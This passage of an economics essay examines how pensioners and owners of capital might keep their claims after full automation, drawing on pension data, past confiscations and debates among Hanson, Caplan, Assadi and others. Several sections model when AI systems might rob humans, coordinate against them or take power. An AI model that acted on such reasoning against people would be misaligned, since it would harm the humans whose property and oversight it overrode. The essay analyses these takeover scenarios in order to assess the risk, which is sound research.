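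An AI salesman could find the families most likely to accept an offer and tailor its pitch to each one. Companies could also bury a bad clause in a long contract or lobby for laws that made such contracts easier to enforce. Fraud is illegal, but people won't sue over fraud they never notice.

Large groups of people have lost their livelihoods lawfully before. Parliament turned much of England's shared farmland into private property, mostly between about 1760 and 1830, and many people who had lived off it became landless workers. Defenders of the change point out that farms became more productive and that living standards later rose for every class, but those who lost their land often died before that happened. They could at least work for wages, which people without property could not do after full automation.

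But owners could have AI advisers as skilled as the salesmen. An adviser could value the $60,000 contract in a second and tell the family to refuse. It could also overcome much of the apathy that Berle and Means's successors describe, because reading a thousand companies' accounts would cost a family almost nothing. Millions of small shareholders could then vote as carefully as one large one.

Even an equally skilled adviser would have less information than the company's AI manager, because it would see only what the company disclosed while the manager saw everything. It might also rely on claims from the seller's web page that the family would never have believed. Any reply based on faithful AI systems also depends on the adviser working for the family rather than for whoever built it. An adviser that earned a commission on the contract might describe it very differently.

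A seller can also keep trying until the family makes a mistake. If the family gets one bad offer a day and its adviser recognizes 99.9% of them, the family still has about a 31% chance of signing at least one in a year. A second adviser whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would cut this to about 0.04%, but a copy of the first would hardly help.

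## What pension funds show about living on claims

Every rich country already supports a large retired population. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, people over 65 make up 19% of the population, up from 14% in 2000, according to Kommersant's *Будущим пенсионерам в ОЭСР рекомендовано увеличить взносы «на старость» на 10%* (2026). Some of them still have jobs, but most live on claims to what younger people produce. The average after-tax income of people over 65 is 87% of the average for the whole population, according to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*.

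On average, public payments make up 56% of that income, work 27%, capital about 10% and occupational pensions 7%. The capital figure includes private pensions that people chose to buy, and some of the income from work may belong to adult children in the same household. Excluding work, about three quarters of the income comes from the state. The shares vary widely by country. Capital provides more than 40% of older people's income in Canada and more than 20% in the United States, while public payments provide about 80% in Austria and France. Most retirees therefore depend less on dividends than the family of four does, and more on something like its public payment.

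At the end of 2025, funded pensions in the OECD held $78 trillion in assets, or 106% of a year's output, up from 62% in 2001, according to Europa Press' *España, entre los países de la OCDE con menos peso del ahorro* (2026). Shared equally among the OECD's roughly 1.4 billion people, that would be about $56,000 each, which would yield $2,800 a year at a 5% return. But Americans hold almost two thirds of the total, and in 17 countries pension assets are worth less than 20% of output, according to Portfolio's *Hiába a rengeteg megtakarítás, súlyos nyugdíjkrízis fenyegeti a fejlett világot* (2026).

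The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study 2026* puts pension assets in 22 markets at $68.3 trillion, or 74% of their output. It leaves out some OECD countries and includes China and India, which have large economies and small pension funds. In the seven largest markets, 63% of the assets are in defined-contribution plans, where the pension depends on what the investments earn, so retirees bear the losses rather than their former employers.

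Norway's government fund is the closest thing to a portfolio owned by a whole nation. It invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and was worth $2.35 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026). That is about $420,000 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. The government's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or about $12,600 per person, more than the $7,500 public payment that each member of the family of four receives. But no Norwegian has an account in the fund. The money goes into the state budget, and parliament decides how to spend it. Public pension reserves elsewhere also have no particular group of owners, whereas the assets in a pension plan belong to its members, as OECD's *Assets earmarked for retirement* explains.

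### How much a fund can pay out forever

Norway's 3% is an estimate of what the fund earns after inflation, so spending at that rate should leave its purchasing power intact. The same limit applies to a household:

**a fund lasts forever if yearly spending ≤ return after inflation × size of the fund**

A retiree with $1 million and a return of 5% after inflation can spend up to $50,000 a year without drawing down her savings. If she spends $60,000 a year, she runs out of money after about 37 years, and if she spends $80,000, after about 20. If she wants her income to keep up with an economy growing by 2% a year, she can spend only 3%, or $30,000 in the first year.

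Returns vary from year to year, and a bad start does lasting damage. Suppose the $1 million earns nothing for ten years, 10% a year for the next ten, and 5% after that. A retiree who takes out $50,000 a year has $500,000 left after the first decade. The 10% returns then just cover her spending, so the fund never recovers. If the first two decades were swapped, she would never run out of money.

| What is left | Bad decade first, spends $50,000 | Good decade first, spends $50,000 | Bad decade first, spends $40,000 |
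|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | $500,000 | $1.8 million | $600,000 |
| After 20 years | $500,000 | $1.3 million | $920,000 |
| After 34 years | $10,000 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |

Decades like the bad one are not rare. Portfolio reports that over the past ten years, pension providers beat inflation in only 24 of the 31 OECD countries with data, and Hungary's beat it by barely 0.2% a year. This is one reason financial planners often suggest withdrawing about 4% of savings in the first year of retirement. In 1994, the planner William Bengen found that an American retiree who did this and then raised her withdrawals with inflation would have had money for at least 30 years in every period he tested.

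She could also spend 5% of what is left each year. The fund then can't run out, but after a decade without returns her income has fallen from $50,000 to about $30,000. After full automation, people would have no wages to fall back on, so they would need larger funds at the start, or a public payment that didn't fall when their investments did.

### Why savings are a claim on other people's output

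Nicholas Barr, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues in *Reforming Pensions* (2000) that a pension fund gives its owner a claim on future production, rather than a store of wealth that will be there when she needs it. A worker can store tins of food for her old age, but she can't store an operation that she will need in 30 years. So she gives up part of what she produces now in return for a claim on what others will produce later. The claim may be an asset, such as a share, or a promise from the government or her children.

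In a funded pension, contributions buy shares and bonds, and retirees later live on the income or sell them. In a pay-as-you-go system, the state collects contributions from this year's workers and pays them straight to this year's retirees. Funding looks safer in that the account holds assets, but under either system somebody has to produce the food and care that retirees want and let retirees have them.

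Suppose 100 workers produce $6 million worth of goods a year and support 33 retirees, which matches the OECD's ratio of people over 65 to people aged 20 to 64 in 2025. If each retiree consumes $45,000, each worker is also left with about $45,000. The ratio should reach 52 to 100 by 2050, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). If output stays the same and retirees still get $45,000 each, each worker is left with about $37,000.

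In a pay-as-you-go system, workers would pay higher taxes. In a funded one, retirees would try to sell more shares than workers wanted to buy, so share prices would fall. If retirees held cash instead, their spending would push up the price of goods. If workers kept their $45,000, each retiree would get only about $29,000 under either system.

Barr accepts that funding helps if it raises output, for example because the extra savings pay for new machines. Foreign assets can help too, since they give retirees a claim on the output of countries with younger workforces. But retirees can use that claim only if foreign governments let them. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Russia still owned but couldn't spend.

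Automation could easily solve the problem of having too few workers. In the example, output has to rise by only about 14% for both workers and retirees to consume as much in 2050 as in 2025, and machines could presumably raise it far more. It would be harder to ensure that whoever controls the machines keeps supplying people who produce nothing.

Governments have taken assets from private pension accounts even though the savers owned them, so ownership may not protect rentiers either. Someone who owns a robot does have a different legal claim from a pensioner in a pay-as-you-go system, because she takes only what her own property produces rather than part of what workers make. That difference might matter to an AI system trained to respect property.

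### How savers have lost their claims

Some of the largest losses came from laws, some from inflation, and some from savers who spent their pensions early.

| Country | When | How much | What savers got instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1914–1923 | Nearly all the value of bonds and bank savings | Partial compensation from 1925 |
| Argentina | 2008 | Close to $30 billion | A public pension |
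| Hungary | 2010–2011 | About 3 trillion forints ($14 billion) | Credit in the state pension system |
| Poland | 2014 | 153 billion złoty ($50 billion) | Credit in the state pension system |
| Chile | 2020–2021 | About $50 billion | Cash |
| Peru | 2020–2025 | Pension assets fell from 22.5% to 9.5% of output | Cash |

Argentina's government announced in October 2008 that it would take over all private pension accounts, and Congress agreed within weeks. More than nine million people had such accounts. The law promised them public pensions at least as good, but they couldn't refuse the exchange.

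Hungary made private pension accounts compulsory in 1998. In 2010 the government suspended contributions to them and then, as Portfolio describes, moved members' savings into the state budget by default. Members could refuse in theory, but they had to declare in person that they wanted to keep their accounts and, under the original terms, stop building up a state pension. About 97% gave up their accounts. Parliament had also just barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget, so savers had little hope of help from the court.

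The Polish government took just over half of every pension account, mainly in its own bonds, and canceled the bonds, which reduced its official debt. Members kept the shares in their accounts and could choose where part of their future contributions went. The Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer in 2015, ruling that the contributions had always been public money.

Barr's reasoning implies that these savers lost less than it might appear, because the governments replaced one claim on future output with another. But a state can cut a pension it has promised more easily than it can confiscate shares. Most rich countries have cut promised pensions by making people wait longer for them. The average retirement age in the OECD will rise from 63.8 to 65.9 by 2060, according to Kommersant. No court treats such a delay as a seizure, even though someone who expects $20,000 a year loses $40,000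 by waiting two more years.

In Chile and Peru, savers themselves withdrew their pension money early. Chile's Congress let people withdraw 10% of their pension savings on three occasions during the pandemic. People with small balances could take everything, and millions ended up with empty accounts. In Peru, more than seven million people made early withdrawals. Many savers needed the cash urgently. A public fund meant to support people permanently after full automation would face the same pressure to allow withdrawals whenever enough voters needed money.

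Inflation ruined Germany's rentiers more thoroughly than any of these laws did. Before the First World War, a dollar cost 4.2 marks. By November 1923, after the government had financed the war and its aftermath partly by printing money, a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. A retired couple whose 100,000 marks in government bonds were worth almost $24,000 in 1914 could no longer have bought a slice of bread with them. People who owned buildings or factories at least still had them.

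The bondholders organized and went to court, and in 1923 Germany's highest court ruled that debtors couldn't pay off old mortgages in worthless marks. A 1925 law restored 25% of the original value of most mortgages but only 2.5% of most government bonds, with more for bondholders who had held theirs longest. Most savers of 75, unlike those of 35, couldn't rebuild their savings from wages.

### Which protections would survive

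Despite these cases, most retirees in rich countries receive their pensions every month. Voting is probably the main reason. Assuming a fifth of the OECD's population is too young to vote, people over 65 make up nearly a quarter of the electorate. People approaching retirement have similar interests. After full automation, almost every voter would live on claims, so hardly anyone would support a party that wanted to abolish all claims.

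This support would not protect every kind of claim. Elected governments carried out the takeovers in Argentina, Hungary and Poland, and voters with little property might vote to confiscate large fortunes. A vote also takes effect only if police officers, soldiers and tax officials enforce it. People do these jobs today, and most of them expect pensions of their own. If machines did the jobs instead, an election would protect people's income only as long as the machines obeyed the government that won it.

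Courts are good at protecting a pension account from a dishonest manager, and AI need not change that. AI lawyers might even make it affordable to sue over small sums. But courts are much less reliable at protecting savings from a parliament, as the Hungarian and Polish savers discovered, and they rely on others to enforce their rulings. People could therefore still use the courts against ordinary fraud, but not against whoever controlled the police and the army.

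Family ties protect retirees because children often help their parents directly, and because many workers would rather pay pension contributions than support their parents themselves. After full automation, people with wealthy relatives could still get help from them, but AI systems would have no parents to support. Developers could train these systems to care about people, but the training would have to work, and later versions would have to care too. Emulations are a partial exception, because each would remember the family of the person it was copied from. But if about 1,000 scans are enough to fill the labor market, as Hanson thinks, almost no family would have a relative among the workers.

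Most workers also expect to retire. Suppose a 40-year-old pays $6,000 a year toward other people's pensions and will receive $20,000 a year from 65 to 85. Abolishing pensions would save her $150,000 in contributions and cost her $400,000 in benefits, so she has a selfish reason to keep the system going. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1958 that an arrangement like this can make every generation better off if each one trusts the next to continue it. Workers with private accounts have a similar reason to oppose confiscation, since they would lose their own savings too.

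Machines would not share workers' reason for protecting pensioners, which is that workers expect to become pensioners themselves. A robot doesn't retire on a pension when it wears out, and an AI system that can run indefinitely would not become too old to work. The nearest equivalent would be an AI system that owned property and expected newer systems to outcompete it. It might want the law to protect owners who can no longer earn anything, but a rule that covered only AI systems could give it that protection.

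## Why anyone would keep protecting human property

Hanson argues that AI systems that own property would be unwise to exclude people from the protection of property law, because taking one group's property makes every other group's property less safe. Even if he is right, people could still lose their income to other people. A government that relies on machines for its money and soldiers may see little reason to look after citizens who provide neither.

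### Hanson's argument for a shared law

In 2009, Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like to live with. Most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Experts at an AI workshop around the same time mostly wanted robots with the right values. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argues that people who can no longer earn a wage should care mainly about whether robots respect property. He compares them to someone choosing a country to retire in, who cares about having friends nearby, low prices and little risk of robbery, not about whether the locals are short or how they answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people's savings could buy a comfortable place in even a very strange world.

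Overcoming Bias' *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains why robots might obey a law protecting human property by comparing humans to retirees. Working people could take everything from retirees today, but they would first have to organize, which is hard, so the retirees must own enough to make it worthwhile. One successful robbery would also make the next easier to organize, and everyone who took part would have to worry about being the next victim. Retirees also live among the people who would rob them, so they would hear of the plan early and could fight back or suggest robbing someone else.

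*The Age of Em* suggests that brain emulations might have a reason to protect human property. They might rely on the same courts, banks and contracts as people, so an attack on human property would threaten their own. Retired emulations would be vulnerable in much the same way as retired humans.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether any of this depends on human feelings. It describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone plotting an attack has to win over a majority of the group before someone reports him. That would be hard among machines too, and machines could also fear being the next target. But the essay warns against taking much comfort from the fact that nobody singles out left-handed people to rob, because sympathy may explain that better than law does, and AI systems may have no sympathy.

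### When robbing people would pay

A short calculation shows how strong the fear of being next has to be. Suppose AI systems could take everything people own at no cost, and would divide it in proportion to what each already had. If they cared only about their average result, then:

**robbing people pays if the added risk of losing everything later < the human share of wealth**

If people own 40% of all wealth, an AI system with $60 could increase its holdings to $100 by robbing them of its share. On average it would gain even if the robbery created a 39% chance that others would later take everything from it. If people own 1%, the same system would gain only about 60 cents, and an added risk of just over 1% would make it lose on average. People would therefore be a little safer from robbery as their share of wealth shrank.

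But the added risk could be close to zero if everyone regarded people as a special case. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats this as the main danger. If society divides neatly into humans and machines, the machines can rob the humans and trust one another to stop there. A wide variety of robots, and of people partly merged with machines, would blur that division, while separate laws for people and machines would sharpen it. American laws against AI personhood treat the two separately, so they could keep more capital in human hands while making it less secure.

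History suggests that robbing one group does wider damage, but that the damage may not prevent the robbery. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't collect debts from people the Inquisition had imprisoned. But the Inquisition continued, because it kept the assets while others bore most of the losses. More recently, though, the Hungarian and Polish governments took pension savings without making houses or bank deposits noticeably less secure.

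### Fast minds and many generations

Caplan objects that even a very stable arrangement would not last long in calendar time if the minds upholding it ran fast enough. He supposes in Econlib that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and from this calculates a risk of about 40% per calendar year.

The result depends on the length of a generation. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 experienced years, or 40 generations of 25 years. If each generation has a 1% chance of robbing people, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. At human speed, the same 1% risk adds up to only 2% over 50 years.

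| Risk per generation | Within 1 calendar year | Within 2 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 55% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 2% |

Someone who lives on her investments for 50 years needs 2,000 generations in a row to leave her property alone. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". Caplan pointed out in a second Econlib post that this reply doesn't answer the calculation that disaster is likely within about a year.

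Caplan adds in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that the risk would probably grow, because emulations would develop a separate identity and separate friendships within a few of their own generations. But he doesn't expect them to rob anyone. He thinks developers would copy only docile, robot-like people, and that humans would stay in charge of these workers.

The calculation is correct if each generation makes a fresh choice with the same odds. But the 1% risk could instead reflect uncertainty about what kind of society the emulations will form. If 99 out of 100 possible societies would never rob people and one would do so immediately, the risk stays at 1% however many generations pass. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Physical limits also matter. A 25-year generation at this speed lasts nine calendar days, which is plenty of time to empty bank accounts but hardly enough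 to build an army.

Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, proposes enforceable contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be much easier than the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors will have good values. The contracts could help, but courts would have to enforce them for as long as the loyalties are meant to last, and Caplan's calculation applies to the courts as well.

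### A law for machines only

Sufficiently capable AI systems might write their own new laws. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI systems to respect one another's property but at some point take that of humans, as has often happened to groups that had wealth but little power. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares human property claims against a superintelligent AI to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

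Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, defends Hanson's side with the example of Alaska. He estimates the state's wealth, excluding federal property, at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He applies the same argument to "pure rentiers". Even if people had no useful work to offer, robbing them would make AI property owners wonder who would be next.

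Fear of being next is not the only thing that could protect Alaskans. They also vote, serve in the army and have relatives in the other 49 states, and Assadi grants that sympathy for them is part of the explanation. Rentiers in a machine economy might have none of these protections.

Assadi also describes when his argument would fail. A single AI system that could defeat everyone else would have no other owners to fear. AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly would not need a general rule against theft, or might settle on a rule that protects all AI systems and nobody else. He considers a sudden leap in AI ability unlikely, and puts the chance that software would rapidly improve itself without more chips at 5 to 10%. If many kinds of AI enter the economy gradually, he expects them to depend on human property law before they are strong enough to replace it.

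Assadi's historical cases are less reassuring. In the 1830s, the United States took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them. He points out that other tribes then had less reason to believe American promises, which worsened the Indian Wars. As in Portugal, the wider harm didn't prevent the seizure. In Tasmania, by contrast, he thinks robbery probably benefited the Europeans, who met a small and technologically isolated population with no authorities they could negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful, clearly separate society of AI systems suddenly confronted them.

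Hanson and Assadi would have to show that AI systems refuse to rob outsiders they don't need, and that they refuse in order to protect their own property. Researchers could test this in simulated markets where agents can vote to seize the holdings of one labeled group. Mowshowitz would have to show that the agents can organize such a seizure and still trust one another afterwards.

### Whether peace would be cheaper

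Barnett has argued that AI systems would usually lose less by trading peacefully than by fighting, even if they could win. The basic reason, which AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) also gives, is that war uses up some resources and destroys others, so both sides could do better by dividing the resources without fighting.

How much this protects people depends on how much wealth a war would destroy. Suppose AI systems would win with a probability of 95%, the winner would take everything left, and the war would destroy 20% of all wealth. On average, AI systems would then get 76% of today's wealth from fighting and people would get 4%. Both sides would prefer any peaceful division that left people with between 4% and 24% to war. If people owned 10%, AI systems would have no reason to attack. If people owned 40%, AI systems would gain by attacking unless people gave up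 at least 16 percentage points. If AI systems were certain to win a war that destroyed only 0.1% of wealth, they would gain by attacking whenever people owned more than 0.1%.

Barnett's reply therefore explains why AI systems would let people keep some of their property better than it explains why they would let people keep all of it. The reply is also less convincing if AI systems grow more powerful over time, because they could demand a new division of property whenever their bargaining position improved.

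Salib and Goldstein formally model the choice between war and trade. People and AI systems each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, both get 3,000 units. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, though both would prefer peace. Legal rights for AI systems make reliable contracts possible, which allows trade. Each round of trade brings each side 3 units, so after 1,667 rounds each has gained more than the 5,000 a successful attack would bring.

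| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People trade** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Peace is now possible but not guaranteed. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace also requires both sides to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would only increase the number of rounds needed. But if each side discounts the future by 0.1% per round, endless trade is worth at most 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough to make peace possible. The rate has to be below 0.06% per round, which is easy to meet if a round lasts a day but very hard if it lasts a year.

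A larger problem for rentiers is that the model requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had nothing to offer, AI systems would do best to seize their resources. Rentiers could offer the use of their machines, but an AI system that pays $100 a day in rent would save $100 a day by taking the machine. People could also sell resources outright, but only until the AI systems had bought everything they wanted. Salib and Goldstein hope that human labor will keep some value for a long time, but Assadi's argument does not depend on labor keeping its value.

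Most of the cited evidence that trade prevents violence comes from groups who benefited from each other's work. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for example, have less religious conflict today. In one experiment closer to the rentier case, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This suggests that owning a stake in the other side's economy can matter in itself, at least for human investors.

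Nobody knows how likely AI systems are to turn on people. In a 2023 survey that Salib and Goldstein cite, thousands of AI researchers estimated about a 19% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly bad outcome. That figure is an opinion about a much broader danger, so it doesn't measure how safe a shareholder would be if people survived.

### States that no longer need their citizens

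People could lose their protection without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may stop collecting taxes for a ruler who angers too many people. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

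Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They compare AI to oil in countries whose rulers live on oil money and neglect their people. Suppose $1 billion spent on schools eventually raises wages by $5 billion, and the government taxes wages at 30%. It gets back $1.5 billion, so even a selfish ruler would build the schools. Once machines do all the work, the schools bring in no tax revenue, so the same ruler would buy a data center instead.

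Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people have plenty of money, perhaps more than ever, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws and run the offices that apply them. In the absolute case, people struggle to get food and housing, or live under a state that treats them as a nuisance. In the earlier example, keeping 40% of a much larger economy was a relative loss, while keeping 5% and ending up with half their original income was an absolute one.

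They fear that the first kind of loss would lead to the second, since people with little influence can't defend what they still have. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would automate their armies to keep up with other governments. Public payments could make people more vulnerable by giving the state economic power over them. The family of four gets $30,000 of its $80,000 from the state, which could stop paying anyone who joined a protest.

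The oil comparison supports only part of this argument. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions, and Qatar treats its citizens generously without letting them choose their rulers. Researchers also disagree about whether oil generally makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally have this effect. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so none is as independent of its people as a fully automated state could be.

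### Why elites shared power

Kulveit and colleagues' worry gains support from a well-known theory of how ordinary people got the vote. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended it to prevent revolution. In the simplest version of their model, a revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, so:

**revolution pays for the poor if the rich's share of income > the fraction of income that revolution destroys**

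Suppose the rich receive 60% of all income, and a revolution would destroy 30% of the total but leave the poor with the remaining 70%, up from 40%. To prevent this, the rich could promise to pay the poor 30% of all income every year. But the poor can organize only occasionally, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, and the rich can break their promise once the threat of revolution has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because the poor can then set taxes themselves.

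Full automation would make revolution more attractive but less likely to succeed. If the poor's share of income fell to 5%, a revolt would be worth trying if it had more than about a 7% chance of success, assuming that it destroyed 30% of income and that the poor got all the rest if they won and nothing if they lost. Against an army of obedient robots, the chance might be 1%, and the rich could then prevent a revolt by paying the poor 0.7% of income.

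People in most rich countries can already vote, so whether elites would take the vote away matters more than whether they would grant it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites support a coup if it would cost them less than the taxes it would save them. Suppose taxes to help the poor take 25% of elites' income, while a coup would cost them 30% because workers would strike and some soldiers would refuse to take part. Elites would then accept the taxes. If machines did the work and the soldiering, the coup might cost them only 5%, and they would support it.

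The historical evidence for the theory is fairly good. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries were more likely to extend the vote when there had been revolutionary unrest elsewhere in Europe. But fear of revolution was probably not the only reason. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of the British elite wanted more voters so that politicians would spend money on sanitation and other public goods instead of favors for a few. Automation would not remove this kind of motive, though rich people who no longer needed workers nearby might care less about sanitation in other people's neighborhoods.

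### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel discuss this theory but doubt that democracy has to end when labor loses its value. They argue that people can get power from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that AI may spread the first kind of power even as it removes the second. For example, someone who could engineer a dangerous virus could demand $100,000 a year for not releasing it. They don't recommend such blackmail, but they think a society could find some milder way to give ordinary people enough power to demand a say. They compare this to how people could go to the gym instead of returning to the fields when work stopped keeping them fit.

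They also expect redistribution to become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies, but machines don't need this encouragement. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so a government could tax it heavily without seeming to threaten everyone's rights.

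This is a good reason to expect a working democracy to look after people who own little. But it assumes that elections still decide what the state does, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. In Mowshowitz's summary, Kulveit replies that people's share of useful military power would fall toward zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working. A state with good enough surveillance could also arrest people before they acted.

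A virus is also a poor example because it endangers people and not machines. It might frighten a human elite, but AI systems that had taken control would have little reason to pay. To pressure them, people would have to threaten power lines or data centers, which the AI systems would guard. A weapon that any individual could use might also persuade voters to accept the surveillance that made protest impossible.

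Trammell and Patel would have to name a kind of disruption that ordinary people would still be able to cause, that could hurt whoever was in charge, and that wouldn't endanger everyone else. They haven't done so yet. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, would have to show that an established democracy serves its citizens less well as its money stops coming from their work. Norway is the closest thing to a test, and so far it is evidence against that claim, but the people who run its oil fields, police and army are still Norwegian voters.

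## Land and status goods that growth cannot multiply

A family whose income rises tenfold can buy at least ten times as many chairs, and robots will probably make chairs cheaper too. But it may be no closer to affording a house overlooking Sydney Harbour, because the other families who want one may also be ten times as rich. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His definition covers anything "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" (quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*) or anything that crowding spoils. There are only so many Rembrandts, only one person can come first in a race, and a quiet beach stops being quiet once everyone can afford to fly there. Other people's attention is also limited, because a million people have only about 16 million waking hours a day between them, however rich they are.

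The economist Robert Frank instead calls a good positional if its value depends on how much of it other people have. Legal Planet's *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good* (2010) cites an example from his work, in which people would rather have a $300,000 house in a city where the median is $200,000 than a $400,000 house where the median is $600,000. Tyssedal (2026), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch's concept, a scarce good in fixed or nearly fixed supply, may explain more. Robots could build everyone a bigger house without changing the ranking Frank describes, but they couldn't build another Sydney Harbour, which is scarce in Hirsch's sense.

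Competition for positional goods can also waste money. If every family in a city pays an extra $50,000 to live near the best school, the school still has the same number of places. The title of Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) describes this problem.

### An auction for a fixed number of places

Suppose a bay has 1,000 identical houses, which their owners rent out each year to the highest bidders. Then:

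**a bidder's part of the houses = the bidder's spending on them / everyone's spending on them**

Suppose 1,000 households rent the 1,000 houses in one place, and each earns $100,000 a year and spends a fifth of it, $20,000, on rent. If all incomes rise tenfold and households still spend the same share, the rent rises to $200,000 and each household still gets one house. But each now has $800,000 a year left for everything else, up from $80,000. This example supports Gershuny (1978), who objected in *Standing on each other's shoulders?* to the idea that economic growth is nothing more than rising prices for scarce positional goods.

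Now suppose that AI systems bid too. People still earn $1 billion in total, ten times what they earned at the start, but that is only 1% of all bidders' income. If everyone spends a fifth of their income on the bay, the rent rises to $20 million a house, and people can afford ten of the 1,000 houses. If AI systems spend nothing on the bay, people keep all 1,000. The table shows the cases in between, where AI systems spend less than a fifth of their income on the bay and people still spend a fifth.

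| Part of their income that AI systems spend on the bay | Rent per house | Houses for people with 1% of all income | Houses for people with 10% of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | $1.2 million | 168 | 690 |
| 0.1% | $299,000 | 669 | 957 |
| 0% | $200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These rents assume that people have 1% of all income. Whether AI systems want the same places as people therefore matters about as much as how rich the systems are. An AI system probably wouldn't pay for a sea view for itself, though a brain emulation that remembered swimming in the sea might.

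The example also assumes that most of the houses no longer belong to people. In the top row, the owners collect a fifth of all income, so people with 1% can own at most one house in 20. If people still owned the bay, they could live in the houses themselves or get rich on the rent.

Some landowners already refuse very high bids. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) describes an offer of $60,000 an acre for 261 acres of farmland. Other farmers have rejected as much as $120,000 an acre, and some refused even when invited to name their price, according to GlobeSt (2026). But property taxes can make it hard to keep refusing. At a 5% return, a house that rents for $20 million a year is worth $400 million. A 1% tax on it would be $4 million a year, four times the income of a household in the example.

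### How much of the rise in house prices is land

The best long-run evidence comes from Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, who collected house prices from 14 rich countries going back to 1870. After inflation, prices changed little until the middle of the twentieth century. Between 1950 and 2012 they rose to 3.3 times their earlier level. To find out how much of this was land, Knoll and colleagues treat a house as a combination of a building and the plot under it:

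**change in house price = (change in land price)^α × (change in building cost)^(1 − α)**

Each change is a multiple, such as 3.3, and α is land's share of the value of a house, which Knoll and colleagues set at one half. Building costs rose by a factor of 1.5, so land prices must have risen by a factor of about 7.5. On these figures, land accounts for 84% of the rise in house prices. The result isn't very sensitive to α. Land accounts for 76% of the rise if α is a quarter and 92% if it is three quarters. Knoll and colleagues mostly infer land prices, but their estimates closely follow recorded prices in the four countries where they could compare them.

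A 7.5-fold rise over 62 years is about 3.3% a year. Output per person grew 2 to 3% a year in most of these countries, and their populations grew as well, so land prices roughly kept up with total income, as they would in the auction for a fixed number of places.

The period before 1950 doesn't fit the auction, because incomes rose for decades while land prices stayed flat or fell. An earlier version of *No price like home* attributes this to much cheaper transport, which brought more land within reach. Someone who can take a train to work can live on what used to be a distant field. Miles and Sefton (2021), in *House Prices and Growth with Fixed Land Supply*, work out how fast travel has to improve for land prices to stay flat in a growing economy. They find that many countries met this condition between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, after which improvements in passenger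 transport slowed.

Rents have risen less than house prices. *The Price of Housing in the United States, 1890-2006* (Lyons, Shertzer and colleagues, 2024) finds that American rents rose by only about 20% after inflation over those 116 years. As with shares, lower interest rates can raise the price of a house even if its rent barely moves. Rent is the better measure of housing costs for a family that only needs somewhere to live, and its slow rise gives little reason to think that growth alone will price people out of housing.

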